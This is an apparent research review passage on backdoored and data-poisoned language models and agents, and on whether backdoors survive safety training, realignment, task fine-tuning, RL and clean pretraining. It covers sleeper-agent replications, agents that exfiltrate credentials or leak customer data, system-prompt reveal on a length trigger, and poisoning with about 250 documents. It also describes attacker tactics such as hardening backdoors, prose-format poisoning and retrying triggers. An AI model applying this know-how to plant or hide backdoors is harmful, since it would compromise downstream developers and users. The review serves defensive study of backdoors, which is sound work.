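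Even the successful treatments did fairly substantial damage to the model's abilities. Pirate training lowered IFEval scores the most, partly because a model asked to repeat a sentence word for word may repeat it in pirate style. The researchers expect that further training would restore most of the lost ability without bringing the backdoor back, but their results from training the pirate style away give some reason to doubt this.

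### What the outcome depended on

The 2024 paper reported that chain-of-thought distillation made backdoors more persistent, but in the replication it made them less persistent at both model sizes. The comparison between the 8-billion-parameter models is uneven because the one trained on ordinary answers received less than a third as much backdoor training. This should have made its backdoor less persistent, since longer backdoor training generally increased persistence in the 70-billion-parameter models, but its backdoor was still the most persistent. The number of copies of the target phrase in each training set could also affect such a comparison, so the reversal may have little to do with reasoning.

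In another unexpected result, helpful and harmless training with distilled answers and the same optimiser mostly stopped the backdoor in the larger model but not in the smaller one. The researchers call this weak evidence that backdoors persist better in smaller models, since other replications with small models suggest the opposite. The 2024 paper varied model size only in its reinforcement learning tests, so the two sets of results don't directly conflict.

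The optimiser used to install the backdoor, which is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, also seemed to matter. Helpful and harmless training mostly stopped the backdoor that the researchers installed with Adam, a standard optimiser, but not the one they installed with SOAP, a newer optimiser. This comparison covers only one pair of models, so the difference could be due to chance. It still matters for a downstream team, because the attacker chooses the optimiser and the team cannot know which one it was.

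The defender's learning rate also had a large effect. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, which is more than the threefold increase that the smaller step size alone would explain. The researchers used higher rates than is normal for models of this size. A team that uses a lower rate to protect the model's abilities may well find the same backdoors more persistent than the table shows.

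The replication also differed from the original in other ways, and nobody has yet separated the effects of these differences. The 2024 team used Claude models that had been trained to be helpful but had not been given safety training, while the Llama models had already received safety training. The replicators also could not tell which optimiser the original team used. They don't dispute the 2024 finding, but predict that pirate training would have stopped those backdoors as well.

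### Suppression and backdoor return

When the researchers trained the pirate-trained models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the second round changed only a small adapter. Pirate training had evidently suppressed the association between the trigger and the phrase without removing it from the model.

The researchers suspect that the pirate style spread from the training prompts to inputs with the trigger, so the model learned to open every answer in a pirate's voice instead of with the phrase. Once they trained that habit away, the phrase could return. This limits the method's practical use, because few companies want a coding assistant that talks like a pirate. They would naturally restore the normal style after pirate training, which is what revived the backdoor.

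In some runs of helpful and harmless training, the backdoor disappeared or became much weaker early on, then returned as the same training continued. To see how often this *backdoor return* happens, the researchers applied helpful and harmless training to copies of the three 70-billion-parameter models, taken at six points during each model's backdoor training. The backdoor returned in several of these 18 runs.

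The researchers don't know why the backdoor returned during training. The training loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor began to return, but not always, and the backdoor also returned at lower learning rates, so unstable training can't be the whole explanation. It returned much less often with pirate training. A shift in how the clean and backdoor gradients line up could produce this pattern, but the researchers did not test for it.

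When a backdoor returns during fine-tuning, a defender who knows the trigger can get different results depending on when they test. A test in the middle of the run would show a low attack success rate (ASR), and another a few hundred steps later might show a high one. A downstream team that doesn't know the trigger can't run these tests, so it can't choose to stop at the low point.

### Backdoors that safety training did clean

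The same researchers also tried helpful and harmless training on three backdoored models that other people had made, and it removed the backdoor from all three with minimal loss of ability. One model came from the organisation Cadenza Labs, and another was an adapter. The third was Sara Price's reconstruction of the 2024 experiment. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes this model as a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters that repeats the same phrase when the trigger appears.

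Models with almost the same target behaviour gave opposite results under the same general kind of safety training. The replicators conclude that backdoors which survive safety training may be harder to install than the 2024 paper suggests. This is reasonable for researchers who follow a standard recipe, but less reassuring about attackers, who can try many recipes, test each against ordinary safety training and release only the model whose backdoor survives.

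### Realignment

A second group of experiments starts from a chat model that already refuses harmful requests. An attacker fine-tunes it to comply, and a defender then fine-tunes it to refuse again (*realignment*). *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections* (Cao, Cao and Chen, 2023) reports such experiments on two Llama 2 chat models and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune.

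The first experiment removed the models' refusals without using a trigger. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the three models complied with between 94% and 100% of 300 harmful test questions. One round of realignment reduced this to zero. On a second set of 50 harmful instructions, realignment reduced compliance from between 80% and 94% to at most 6%.

Realignment took very little data. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a single pass through 20 examples of refusals was enough. The Llama models were trained on 20 refusals plus 400 ordinary conversations, and adding the conversations made realignment work better.

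Cao and colleagues then made the harmful behaviour depend on a trigger, so that the models would still refuse when an auditor asked the same questions without it. With short triggers of a few words, the backdoored models complied with more than 90% of triggered requests in the larger test set. Li and colleagues say in their survey of fine-tuning security that these backdoors became nearly ineffective after the first round of realignment. Backdoors with longer triggers kept a high attack success rate after several rounds.

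Cao and colleagues explain the difference by looking at which neurons were active. When a short trigger accompanied a harmful request, activity in the model's middle layers still mostly reflected the request. Refusal training on untriggered requests therefore changed the pathway the backdoor used. With a longer trigger, the activity mostly reflected the trigger, and refusal training had less effect on this activity.

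This explanation is similar to the one for pirate training: the more the model treats triggered inputs like ordinary ones, the more training on clean data affects the backdoor. It also suggests a drawback for the attacker, because a long trigger is harder to slip into a conversation unnoticed. Li and colleagues question how natural such triggers would look in practice.

Li and colleagues go further and say that simple realignment can eliminate several other kinds of backdoor that attackers plant through fine-tuning data. To support this, they cite earlier studies of models whose refusals an attacker had removed without a trigger, as in Cao and colleagues' first experiment. Such models misbehave on the defender's own training questions, so these studies are weak evidence for a claim about backdoors.

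The survey also includes a contrary result from Xu and colleagues, who planted backdoors by altering the task instructions in fine-tuning data. These backdoors still worked at a high rate after further fine-tuning on other datasets. Of the defences tested, only reinforcement learning from human feedback showed some promise. The two findings can both be right, because most of Xu and colleagues' tests used classification tasks, and fine-tuning on other datasets is a weaker treatment than realignment.

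### What a fixed phrase can show

A *model organism* is a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw in order to study it. *Three types of model organism*, a short essay on how to use them, puts sleeper agents in a worst-case category. They are meant to stress-test safety techniques by making the problem as hard as possible, not to show how a flaw would arise in practice. If ordinary safety training removes the flaw, the model is a poor stress test, because almost any technique would appear to work on it.

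A fixed phrase works well as a test backdoor's output because it is harmless, a simple program can count it, and no normal answer contains it. One model that keeps producing the phrase after safety training is enough to prove that safety training doesn't always remove a backdoor. That result doesn't show whether a backdoor more useful to an attacker would also survive.

A real target behaviour would usually be more complicated than repeating a phrase, which takes almost no skill. A model that inserts a security flaw into code has to understand the user's request, write a program that works and place the flaw somewhere plausible. Li and colleagues note that once a backdoored model has produced the first token of a fixed target sequence, the rest tends to follow with high probability. Whether the model completes the phrase therefore depends mostly on how the answer begins, which may be why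 a treatment that changes the opening of every answer works so well. Pirate training might do much less against a backdoor that inserts flaws into code, because the model could greet the user as a pirate and still write the flaw.

There is some direct evidence that fixed text is a special case. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) planted several kinds of backdoor in language models, then trained them away one at a time using their known triggers. Removing one often weakened others. For example, removing a backdoor that switched the answer's language weakened one that changed its letter case, and vice versa. Backdoors that made the model continue with a fixed text were the exception in every model studied. Their average ASR stayed close to 100% when the training targeted other kinds.

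Whether a backdoor survives safety fine-tuning also depends on its target behaviour. Refusal training directly opposes a backdoor like Cao and colleagues', but helpful and harmless examples conflict only loosely with a backdoor that repeats a hostile phrase when triggered. Neither kind of data conflicts with a backdoor that recommends one company's products.

Model organisms can also be damaged in ways that a released model would not be. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* found that most of the ones it tested did well on MMLU but were considerably worse than their original models at following instructions, and also worse at predicting ordinary web text. None performed close to its original on all the tests. An attacker who wanted people to adopt a model would have to avoid this damage, and a backdoor installed under that constraint might be easier or harder to remove. The Llama replication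 did include an instruction-following test, which could detect some of the damage that MMLU would miss.

### Why a fall in ASR does not prove removal

An ASR of zero means that the target behaviour did not appear in the tested responses, but the sample may have been too small to reveal it. If a model shows the behaviour on none of 100 triggered prompts, its true rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, Pass@32 would be about 62%.

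The behaviour can also disappear because the model has become worse. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The hint works like a trigger, although they did not assume an attacker. They measured the *exploit rate*, the share of questions that the model answers correctly without the hint but answers with the planted wrong answer when the hint is present.

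They then tried to suppress the cheating, with the advantage of knowing what the hints looked like. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Treatment | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with hint | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 9.7% | 71.9% |
| SFT on hinted questions with correct answers | 47.4% | 45.6% | 3.9% |
| Gradient ascent (training away from the cheating answers) | 39.5% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
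| Reinforcement learning | 25.1% | 1.3% | 74.8% |
| PEARL | 49.7% | 48.1% | 1.6% |

Gradient ascent produced the lowest exploit rate of any treatment. The model stopped giving the planted answer but did not regain the ability to give the right one, answering fewer than 1% of hinted questions correctly.

Reinforcement learning alone failed on the smaller model, although it cut the exploit rate of a larger one, GPT-OSS with 20 billion parameters, from 70.3% to 6.6%. The method compares several answers to the same question and moves the model towards the better ones. If a model cheats on every attempt, all its answers receive the same score and there is nothing to learn from. Running SFT first gave the smaller model some honest answers to build on, and reinforcement learning then reduced its exploit rate to 1.3%.

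He and colleagues next tested whether the suppression would last by training the treated models further on either the data that had originally taught them to cheat or 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. Models treated with SFT often went back to cheating easily. The unrelated examples give clearer evidence of suppression, because the cheating data can teach the behaviour again from scratch. On the smaller model, however, SFT withstood heavy retraining on the cheating data better than the researchers' own method did.

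That method, PEARL, addresses a weakness in ordinary safety training, which mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. The researchers saved answers in which the model cheated, cut them off at random points, and rewarded the model for recovering from there. The model therefore learned both to start good answers and to abandon bad ones partway through. PEARL had the lowest relapse rate in most of their settings. A downstream team couldn't use this method against an unknown backdoor because they would have no bad answers to save.

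A trigger can also keep some of its effect after the target behaviour has stopped. Huang and colleagues planted backdoors in agents based on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and taught the agents to produce a particular phrase whenever they recognised the trigger. In some runs, they then trained an agent to acknowledge the trigger but decline the malicious action. The attack success rate (ASR) fell to nearly zero, but the agent still recognised the trigger every time. ASR therefore cannot distinguish a model that no longer recognises its trigger from one that still does. The result doesn't show that recognition normally survives, because the agent was trained to keep acknowledging the trigger.

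In other runs, Huang and colleagues installed a second backdoor on top of the first. Sometimes the first trigger then set off the second backdoor's action, so it still controlled the agent even though the original backdoor's attack success rate had fallen.

They also examined an agent that had returned to normal behaviour, using a method that estimates which output tokens each layer of the model is promoting. When the input contained the original trigger, most of the later layers favoured the normal answer, but tokens related to the trigger were still among the ten most strongly promoted. This was a single illustrated case, and such traces do not necessarily mean that further training would bring the behaviour back. The researchers tested that directly in the pirate-trained Llama models and found that further training did bring the behaviour back.

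## Experiments that train a backdoored model for a new task

Most teams that adapt a model choose training data to teach it a task, such as fixing software bugs or handling customer orders, rather than to remove a backdoor. In the chat-model experiments, the defender's examples showed how a model should behave, and the researchers knew the trigger, so they could check whether training had removed the backdoor. A team that trains a coding agent has no such examples and doesn't know the trigger. It trains the model on bug fixes and rewards it for solving tasks, so any weakening of a backdoor is a side effect.

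### Software agents through SFT and RL

Zhan and colleagues followed a backdoor through both stages of such training. They used three open-weight Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, and ran them inside SWE-agent, a framework that lets a model read files, edit them and run commands. The trigger was a code comment, which an attacker could leave in a public repository. The backdoor was meant to make the model run a command that sent a file of credentials to the attacker.

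The simulated developer knew nothing about the backdoor. It first ran 3,000 SFT updates on 5,000 recordings of an agent successfully fixing bugs. Each update used eight recordings, so training went through the whole set almost five times. The developer then ran 150 RL updates on a separate set of 1,600 bug-fixing tasks, with the model making four attempts at each task. An attempt that fixed the bug scored 1, a failed fix received partial credit for resembling the correct one, and an attempt that produced no fix scored 0.

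To measure the attack success rate (ASR), the researchers took 100 recordings of agents at work, cut each one off partway, inserted the trigger and let the model take the next step. An attack succeeded only if the model produced a valid command with the right file and address, rather than merely mentioning the command. In the main setting, they inserted the trigger at a random point in the interaction. In the other, they inserted it at the earliest possible point to test whether the backdoor would work with little history before it.

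| Model | Random position: after SFT | Random position: after RL | First position: after SFT | First position: after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, ordinary backdoor | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7B, ordinary backdoor | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30B, ordinary backdoor | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |
| 3B, hardened before release | 21% | 22% | 1% | 1% |
| 7B, hardened before release | 74% | 76% | 34% | 42% |
| 30B, hardened before release | 37% | 36% | 34% | 33% |

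In the main setting, all three ordinary backdoors initially produced the target behaviour on 100% of inputs with the trigger. SFT caused nearly all of the decline in this rate, and RL then changed it by at most one input in 100. The target behaviour did not appear on the 100 matching inputs without the trigger at any point the researchers checked during RL.

The attacker had given the hardened models extra training, which increased the strength and gradient compatibility of their backdoors. This greatly raised the attack success rate on the 7-billion-parameter model, to 74% after supervised fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. The gain was much smaller on the 3-billion-parameter model, so an attacker can't count on hardening to work as well on every model.

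The most surprising result is the rise from 6% to 12% in the 30-billion-parameter model during training that never involved the trigger. With 100 inputs, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at roughly 2% to 13% and 6% to 20%. The researchers used the same inputs both times and always took the model's most likely next token, so random sampling of the outputs did not cause the change. But another training run might not reproduce it, and Zhan and colleagues leave open both what caused it and whether it is reproducible. The model solved slightly fewer test problems after RL than before it, which counts against the explanation that RL simply made the agent better at issuing valid commands, including malicious ones.

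ASR rose more in the researchers' earlier experiments, where the attacker's and developer's data partly overlapped. With the trigger in the first position, the 7-billion-parameter model's ASR went from 51% after SFT to 70% after RL. In the main setting, the 3-billion-parameter model had an ASR of 49% after SFT and 55% after RL, far higher than when the two parties' data were strictly separated. Such overlap is plausible in practice, since both parties may use the same public datasets. But the overlap may not explain the higher figures, because the data that planted the backdoor shared only two complete recordings with the developer's SFT data, although the two sets may have shared more of the underlying tasks.

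### How far these measurements reach

The experiments cover one agent framework, one trigger and one target behaviour, and they assume the attacker knows the framework and the kind of work the agent will do. The 100 triggered inputs per setting are also too few to answer finer questions, such as whether larger models lose their backdoors more easily. The main-setting results after SFT were 8%, 20% and 7% in order of model size, with no clear trend.

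Each measurement also covers only one step. A working agent may take dozens of steps with the triggering comment still in its history, and it could issue the command at any of them. The share of whole tasks in which the backdoor fires could therefore be higher than the rates in the table.

The 30-billion-parameter results have a more serious weakness. Inserting the backdoor had already cut the number of problems the model solved from 101 to 20 out of 300, a drop that a buyer might notice.

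The developer's training didn't repair the damage either. The model solved 16 problems after SFT and 14 after RL, even though its training loss fell from about 0.22 to below 0.03 and its RL reward rose. A team that saw these test scores would probably start again with another model. The experiment shows that a backdoor can survive in a damaged 30-billion-parameter agent, but it is weaker evidence that a backdoor would survive in an agent that a company would want to deploy.

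The 7-billion-parameter model is a more realistic case. The backdoored version solved 13 problems on release, 20 after SFT and 27 after RL. A developer tracking these scores would have seen steady progress, while the attack success rate in the main setting stayed at 20% throughout RL.

### Customer-service and web agents

*Malice in Agentland* reports much higher persistence. Boisvert and colleagues planted backdoors that made two kinds of agent leak private information when they encountered the trigger. One kind handled customer requests in τ-Bench, a test in which an agent uses tools and talks to a simulated customer. The other carried out tasks on websites in a test called WebArena.

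The researchers then fine-tuned the backdoored models on clean data. The customer-service agents had learned the backdoor from online shopping tasks. Their clean data contained up to 5,000 examples of airline bookings and general tool use, and their ASR stayed above 90%. The web agents' clean data came from the same collection that had carried the backdoor, with every poisoned example removed, and their ASR stayed at 100%.

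The amount of training probably explains much of the contrast with the software agents. The customer-service agents were trained for two passes through 5,000 examples, or about 310 updates, at a learning rate of 0.000001. Zhan and colleagues used nearly ten times as many updates at 50 times that rate. Multiplying the number of updates by the learning rate gives a crude measure of how far training could move the weights, and by that measure their SFT was almost 500 times as large.

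Gentle training is a less convincing explanation for the web agents. Boisvert and colleagues give learning rates of 0.00001 to 0.00002 for their web experiments, and two passes through the full clean dataset would take about 700 updates. This training is still lighter than the software agents' SFT, but by a factor of roughly ten to twenty. The attacker had also trained the web agents much more heavily. About 11,000 of their roughly 45,000 training examples carried the backdoor, whereas Zhan and colleagues used 2,345 poisoned examples.

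The figures are also higher because they count every task in which the agent leaks data at least once. An agent with a 50% chance of leaking data at each of five independent opportunities will do so in 97% of tasks. If the rate per opportunity fell from 100% to 50%, the rate per task would therefore fall by only about three percentage points.

Boisvert and colleagues also tested RL, starting from a customer-service model whose fine-tuning data was 5% poisoned. The model had received no clean SFT since then, so the backdoor was still at nearly full strength. They trained it on 200 shopping tasks without the trigger and rewarded it only for completing each task.

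| Stage | Tasks completed | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| After one pass | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| After two passes | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| After three passes | 45.3% | 99.6% |

RL for task success made the agent clearly more useful and left the backdoor almost unchanged. Zhan and colleagues saw a similar pattern when SFT had already weakened the backdoors. RL mostly left them at that weaker level.

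Boisvert and colleagues explain this by pointing out that an agent can leak a customer's details and still complete the order, so a reward for completed orders doesn't discourage the leak. They suggest that future work try rewards for individual steps, which could penalise the malicious one. This would help if the trigger appeared during training, but in their experiment it never did, so even a perfect step-by-step reward would have had no leak to penalise.

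The researchers also built a backdoor that made the web agent leave for an attacker's website. With that backdoor, the agent completed only 5% of tasks, compared with 14% to 16% for agents that leaked data after the same amount of poisoning. If triggers did appear during RL, a reward for finishing the task would therefore discourage leaving for another website far more than leaking data.

### Training on an unrelated task

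A team may also take a general model and train it to do one narrow job. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor would survive this training. Their trigger was the length of the input, so the text could be ordinary. Once the input passed a certain length, the model revealed its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives it before the user's first message.

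The researchers planted this backdoor using programming examples, and on that task it worked on every test input a few tokens past the threshold. They then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, and the attack success rate fell to about 40%. The model sorted articles with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never had a backdoor, so testing accuracy on the new task would not have revealed the backdoor.

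This result is notable because ordinary text often meets a length trigger. News articles vary in length, so some of the training articles probably crossed the threshold while carrying a correct topic label. If so, the clean training directly contradicted the backdoor on those examples, which would not happen with a secret string.

In another experiment, Wen and colleagues planted a backdoor in a news classifier while mixing in up to 100 inputs that met the trigger condition but had correct labels. A trigger that covered every input length above a threshold still had an ASR of 95%, while one that required an exact length fell to 78%. This gives some idea of how much such contradictions matter, but the test was easier for the backdoor than later fine-tuning because the attacker's examples were in the same training set.

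The 40% figure comes from one backdoor and one new task, and other studies have had different results. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* reports that backdoors with fixed triggers almost disappeared from small film-review models after further training on programming and mathematics. A backdoor can therefore survive training on a new task alone, but does not always do so.

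### Why a low residual rate still matters

SFT cut the ASR from 100% to 7%, but the attacker may not need a reliable backdoor. If attempts are independent, Pass@32 fell only from 100% to 1 − 0.93³², or about 90%.

The table shows the chance of at least one success at a rate of 7% and at the lowest and highest non-zero rates that the ordinary backdoors kept after RL.

| ASR on one attempt | 10 attempts | 32 attempts | 100 attempts |
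|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 48% | 87% |
| 7% | 52% | 90% | over 99% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99% | over 99% |

A stolen password remains stolen even if the agent behaves properly the next 31 times.

The calculation depends on the attempts being independent, and often they are not. Zhan and colleagues always chose the model's most likely next token, so an identical input should produce the same output every time. Their 7% means that the backdoor worked on seven inputs and failed on the other 93. Repeating one of those 93 inputs 32 times would not set it off. The 90% figure applies if the attacker's trigger appears in 32 different contexts, drawn at random from a large pool in which 7% set off the backdoor.

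Deployed agents usually generate text with some randomness, so they fall between these extremes. Hu and colleagues, whose agents were backdoored during pretraining, reported both single-attempt ASR and Pass@32. After RL, Pass@32 was far below what 32 independent attempts would give.

| Model and trigger | ASR on one attempt | Pass@32 if attempts were independent | Measured Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
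| 4B, rare string | 1.8% | 44% | 10.5% |
| 1.7B, ordinary file path | 10.9% | 98% | 51.9% |

The gap arises because some prompts trigger the backdoor often and others almost never do, so repetition helps the attacker only on the first kind. Part of the gap also arises because each figure is an average over three training runs that differed in how effective the backdoor was. For the rare string, though, the reported range across runs suggests that most of the gap comes from differences between prompts.

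How independent the attempts are in a real deployment depends on where the trigger appears. If it is in a comment in one file that the same agent opens every morning, the attacker gets many similar attempts, which will tend to succeed or fail together. The attempts are more varied if the comment is copied into hundreds of projects. Security measures can also link the outcomes. For example, if the agent runs on a machine that can't contact unknown addresses, every attempt to send data to one will fail.

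An attacker who can use the finished agent can try the trigger in different positions and keep the ones that work. In the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate after all the developer's training was 2% with the trigger in the first position and 20% with it in a random one.

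## Experiments that plant the backdoor in pretraining data

In the chat-model and coding-agent experiments, researchers planted the backdoor after pretraining. An attacker needs far less access to poison the pretraining data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that public discussion pages are a feasible route into the web crawls that developers train on. But the backdoor then has to survive the rest of pretraining and every later stage, none of which the attacker controls.

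Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran the first test of this kind in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then applied clean supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training. A backdoor that made the model write gibberish still worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and it survived even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. A backdoor that made the model repeat its prompt also survived, as did an untriggered bias towards certain products and false facts. A backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests did not consistently increase unsafe answers.

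### A number of documents rather than a percentage

Developers usually train larger models on more data, so if an attack always needed 0.1% of the corpus, larger models would be harder to poison because the attacker would have to plant more text. Souly and colleagues tested this by training models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. The table uses the average length of their poisoned documents, 1,680 tokens.

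| Model size | Training tokens | Documents needed to reach 0.1% | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,000 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of data, and ran each setup three times, for a total of 72 models. The target behaviour was again gibberish, which they measured with *perplexity*. Perplexity is low for predictable text and high for random text. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly broken down.

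With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In a summary, Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, reports a final perplexity increase of about 240 for the smallest model and 400 to 500 for the two largest. With 100 poisoned documents, no model learned the backdoor, perhaps because that was just too few. In the charts, the two largest models began producing gibberish only after seeing roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents.

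Changing the amount of clean data made little difference to the two smaller models or to the language-switching backdoor in Pythia. When Souly and colleagues varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1% and 5%, the attack success rate (ASR) depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Putting many poisoned examples in the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the association.

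Clean text does little to dilute the poisoned examples, partly because it doesn't contain the trigger. Clean fine-tuning can leave a backdoor intact for the same reason. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution that occurs.

Clean examples can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the original model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that contained the name and to none of the prompts without it.

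They argue that if every list in the training data is poisoned, the model can't learn whether the name or the list-writing task triggers the German. Clean lists show that the name does. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and unrelated instructions weakened it. Random web text is therefore unlikely to help an attacker this much, but a fine-tuning dataset with many similar tasks might.

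The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. They taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. Over the same range of dataset sizes, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch to German with an attack success rate above 80% after 50 to 90 poisoned examples. The learning rate had a larger effect than dataset size, and lowering it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

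The threshold depends on the behaviour, though, so the figure of 250 documents doesn't apply to every backdoor. In *SilentCall* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model learned during fine-tuning to make a hidden tool call. Across 161 runs, the backdoor never reached an attack success rate of 90% with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when 750 made up nearly half the dataset. Reaching 90% became common at about 1,000 examples. Near the threshold, whether the model learned the backdoor depended on the random seed.

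### What later clean training removed

Clean data affects a backdoor differently when it is mixed with poisoned data than when it comes afterwards. In a mixed dataset, the model continues to train on new poisoned examples, which can restore the backdoor as clean examples weaken it. Later training on clean data alone includes no poisoned examples to reinforce the backdoor.

Souly and colleagues trained Pythia until the language-switching backdoor had an attack success rate (ASR) of nearly 100%, then continued with at least 1,700 steps of clean pretraining. The ASR fell slowly, and how slowly depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so neither the initial ASR nor its early decline reliably shows how much of a backdoor will remain. The researchers compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion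 about which kind makes a backdoor last longest.

In another run, they inserted five batches of poisoned data near the end of Pythia's pretraining, which consists of 143,000 batches. During the remaining clean training, the ASR fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of steps. With this kind of decline, steps 100 to 1,000 would weaken the backdoor only about as much as steps 10 to 100 did, and each further reduction of that size would take ten times as much training as the one before.

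The same clean training made the backdoor more precise. Just after the poisoning, strings that resembled the trigger sometimes also made the model switch to German. These strings soon stopped working, while the real trigger continued to work much of the time. A tester who guessed a nearly correct trigger would therefore have been more likely to notice the backdoor before the clean training than after it.

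Long fine-tuning on clean data did remove a backdoor. When the researchers fine-tuned the Llama model on all the poisoned examples first and then on harmless ones, the ASR fell to nearly zero after 100,000 examples, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

They also tried a stand-in for safety training. Since German represented bad behaviour in the language-switching experiments, they trained the models to answer in English even when the question was in German. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced the attack success rate to below 30%, though not to zero. In Pythia, 2,000 examples reduced it to nearly zero, with or without ordinary instruction training beforehand.

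This test favoured the defender because the training directly opposed the target behaviour. A real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to oppose. Souly and colleagues say they have not assessed how likely their pretraining backdoors are to survive realistic safety training, so their figure of 250 documents describes what it takes to plant a backdoor in a base model rather than a finished product.

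### From poisoned text to a working agent

Hu and colleagues tracked backdoors from pretraining to the finished agent. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and turned each into an agent that works through a computer's command line. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. Because the attacker can replace that script at any time, the same command can cause whatever damage they later choose.

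All the training after pretraining was clean. SFT used command-line tasks, general instructions and safety examples. Preference training then used pairs of safer and less safe answers, and reinforcement learning (RL) rewarded the agent for completing command-line tasks. One trigger was a rare string, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name.

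The table gives the average Pass@32 over three training runs, followed by the single-attempt ASR of the finished agent.

| Trigger and model size | After pretraining | After SFT | After preference training | After RL | Single attempt after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string, 0.6B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string, 1.7B | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string, 4B | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
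| File path, 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path, 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path, 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |

The finished 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command on about half of individual attempts when the request contained the file path. After SFT, new paths worked about as well as paths from the poisoned documents, with Pass@32 of 92.0% and 92.2% respectively.

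The gap between the two triggers is harder to interpret because the researchers tested them on different kinds of request. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is natural. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks such as listing files, and the researchers excluded requests to download or install anything. Some of the gap may therefore come from the tasks.

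The tasks also matter for the near-zero rate without the trigger. The researchers measured that rate on ordinary command-line requests and on the rare-string tasks with the string removed. Unpoisoned models never ran the attacker's command, even on the setup requests. But the published controls don't include poisoned agents handling setup requests that contain a different company's path, which would be the closest comparison for the most successful backdoor. That backdoor might also fire on some of those requests.

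Some poisoned documents showed the association in example conversations, as Zhang and colleagues had done in 2024, and others stated it in ordinary prose. The format made a large difference. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the file-path trigger, Pass@32 after RL was 3.2% with the conversations and 92.7% with the prose. Hu and colleagues suggest that the conversations taught a way of responding, which clean conversations could overwrite, while the prose taught something more like a fact. Clean training showed the agent how to use commands without contradicting that fact. The prose is also harder to filter out, since it looks like other technical writing.

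### Why preference training left these backdoors alone

Preference training hardly changed the ASR at any size, possibly in part because there was so little of it. The 9,369 pairs amounted to about 220 updates, compared with about 11,000 in SFT, and the learning rate was a fortieth of SFT's.

The content of the training probably matters too. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoned SFT data gave a model a backdoor for harmful compliance, with an ASR above 90%. Clean preference training deactivated the backdoor. Afterwards, a separate model that scores response quality gave similar scores to responses with and without the trigger. Like refusal training, safety preferences directly oppose harmful compliance, but they have little bearing on which command an agent should use to set up a server.

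The 2024 results fit this explanation, since safety training overwrote the backdoor for harmful compliance but left the one for gibberish. But Zhang and colleagues offer another possible reason. When the trigger was present, their models often produced incoherent text instead of a harmful answer, so they may not have been capable enough to learn the behaviour properly. A more capable model might learn it better and keep it longer.

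### Backdoors that a test of the base model would miss

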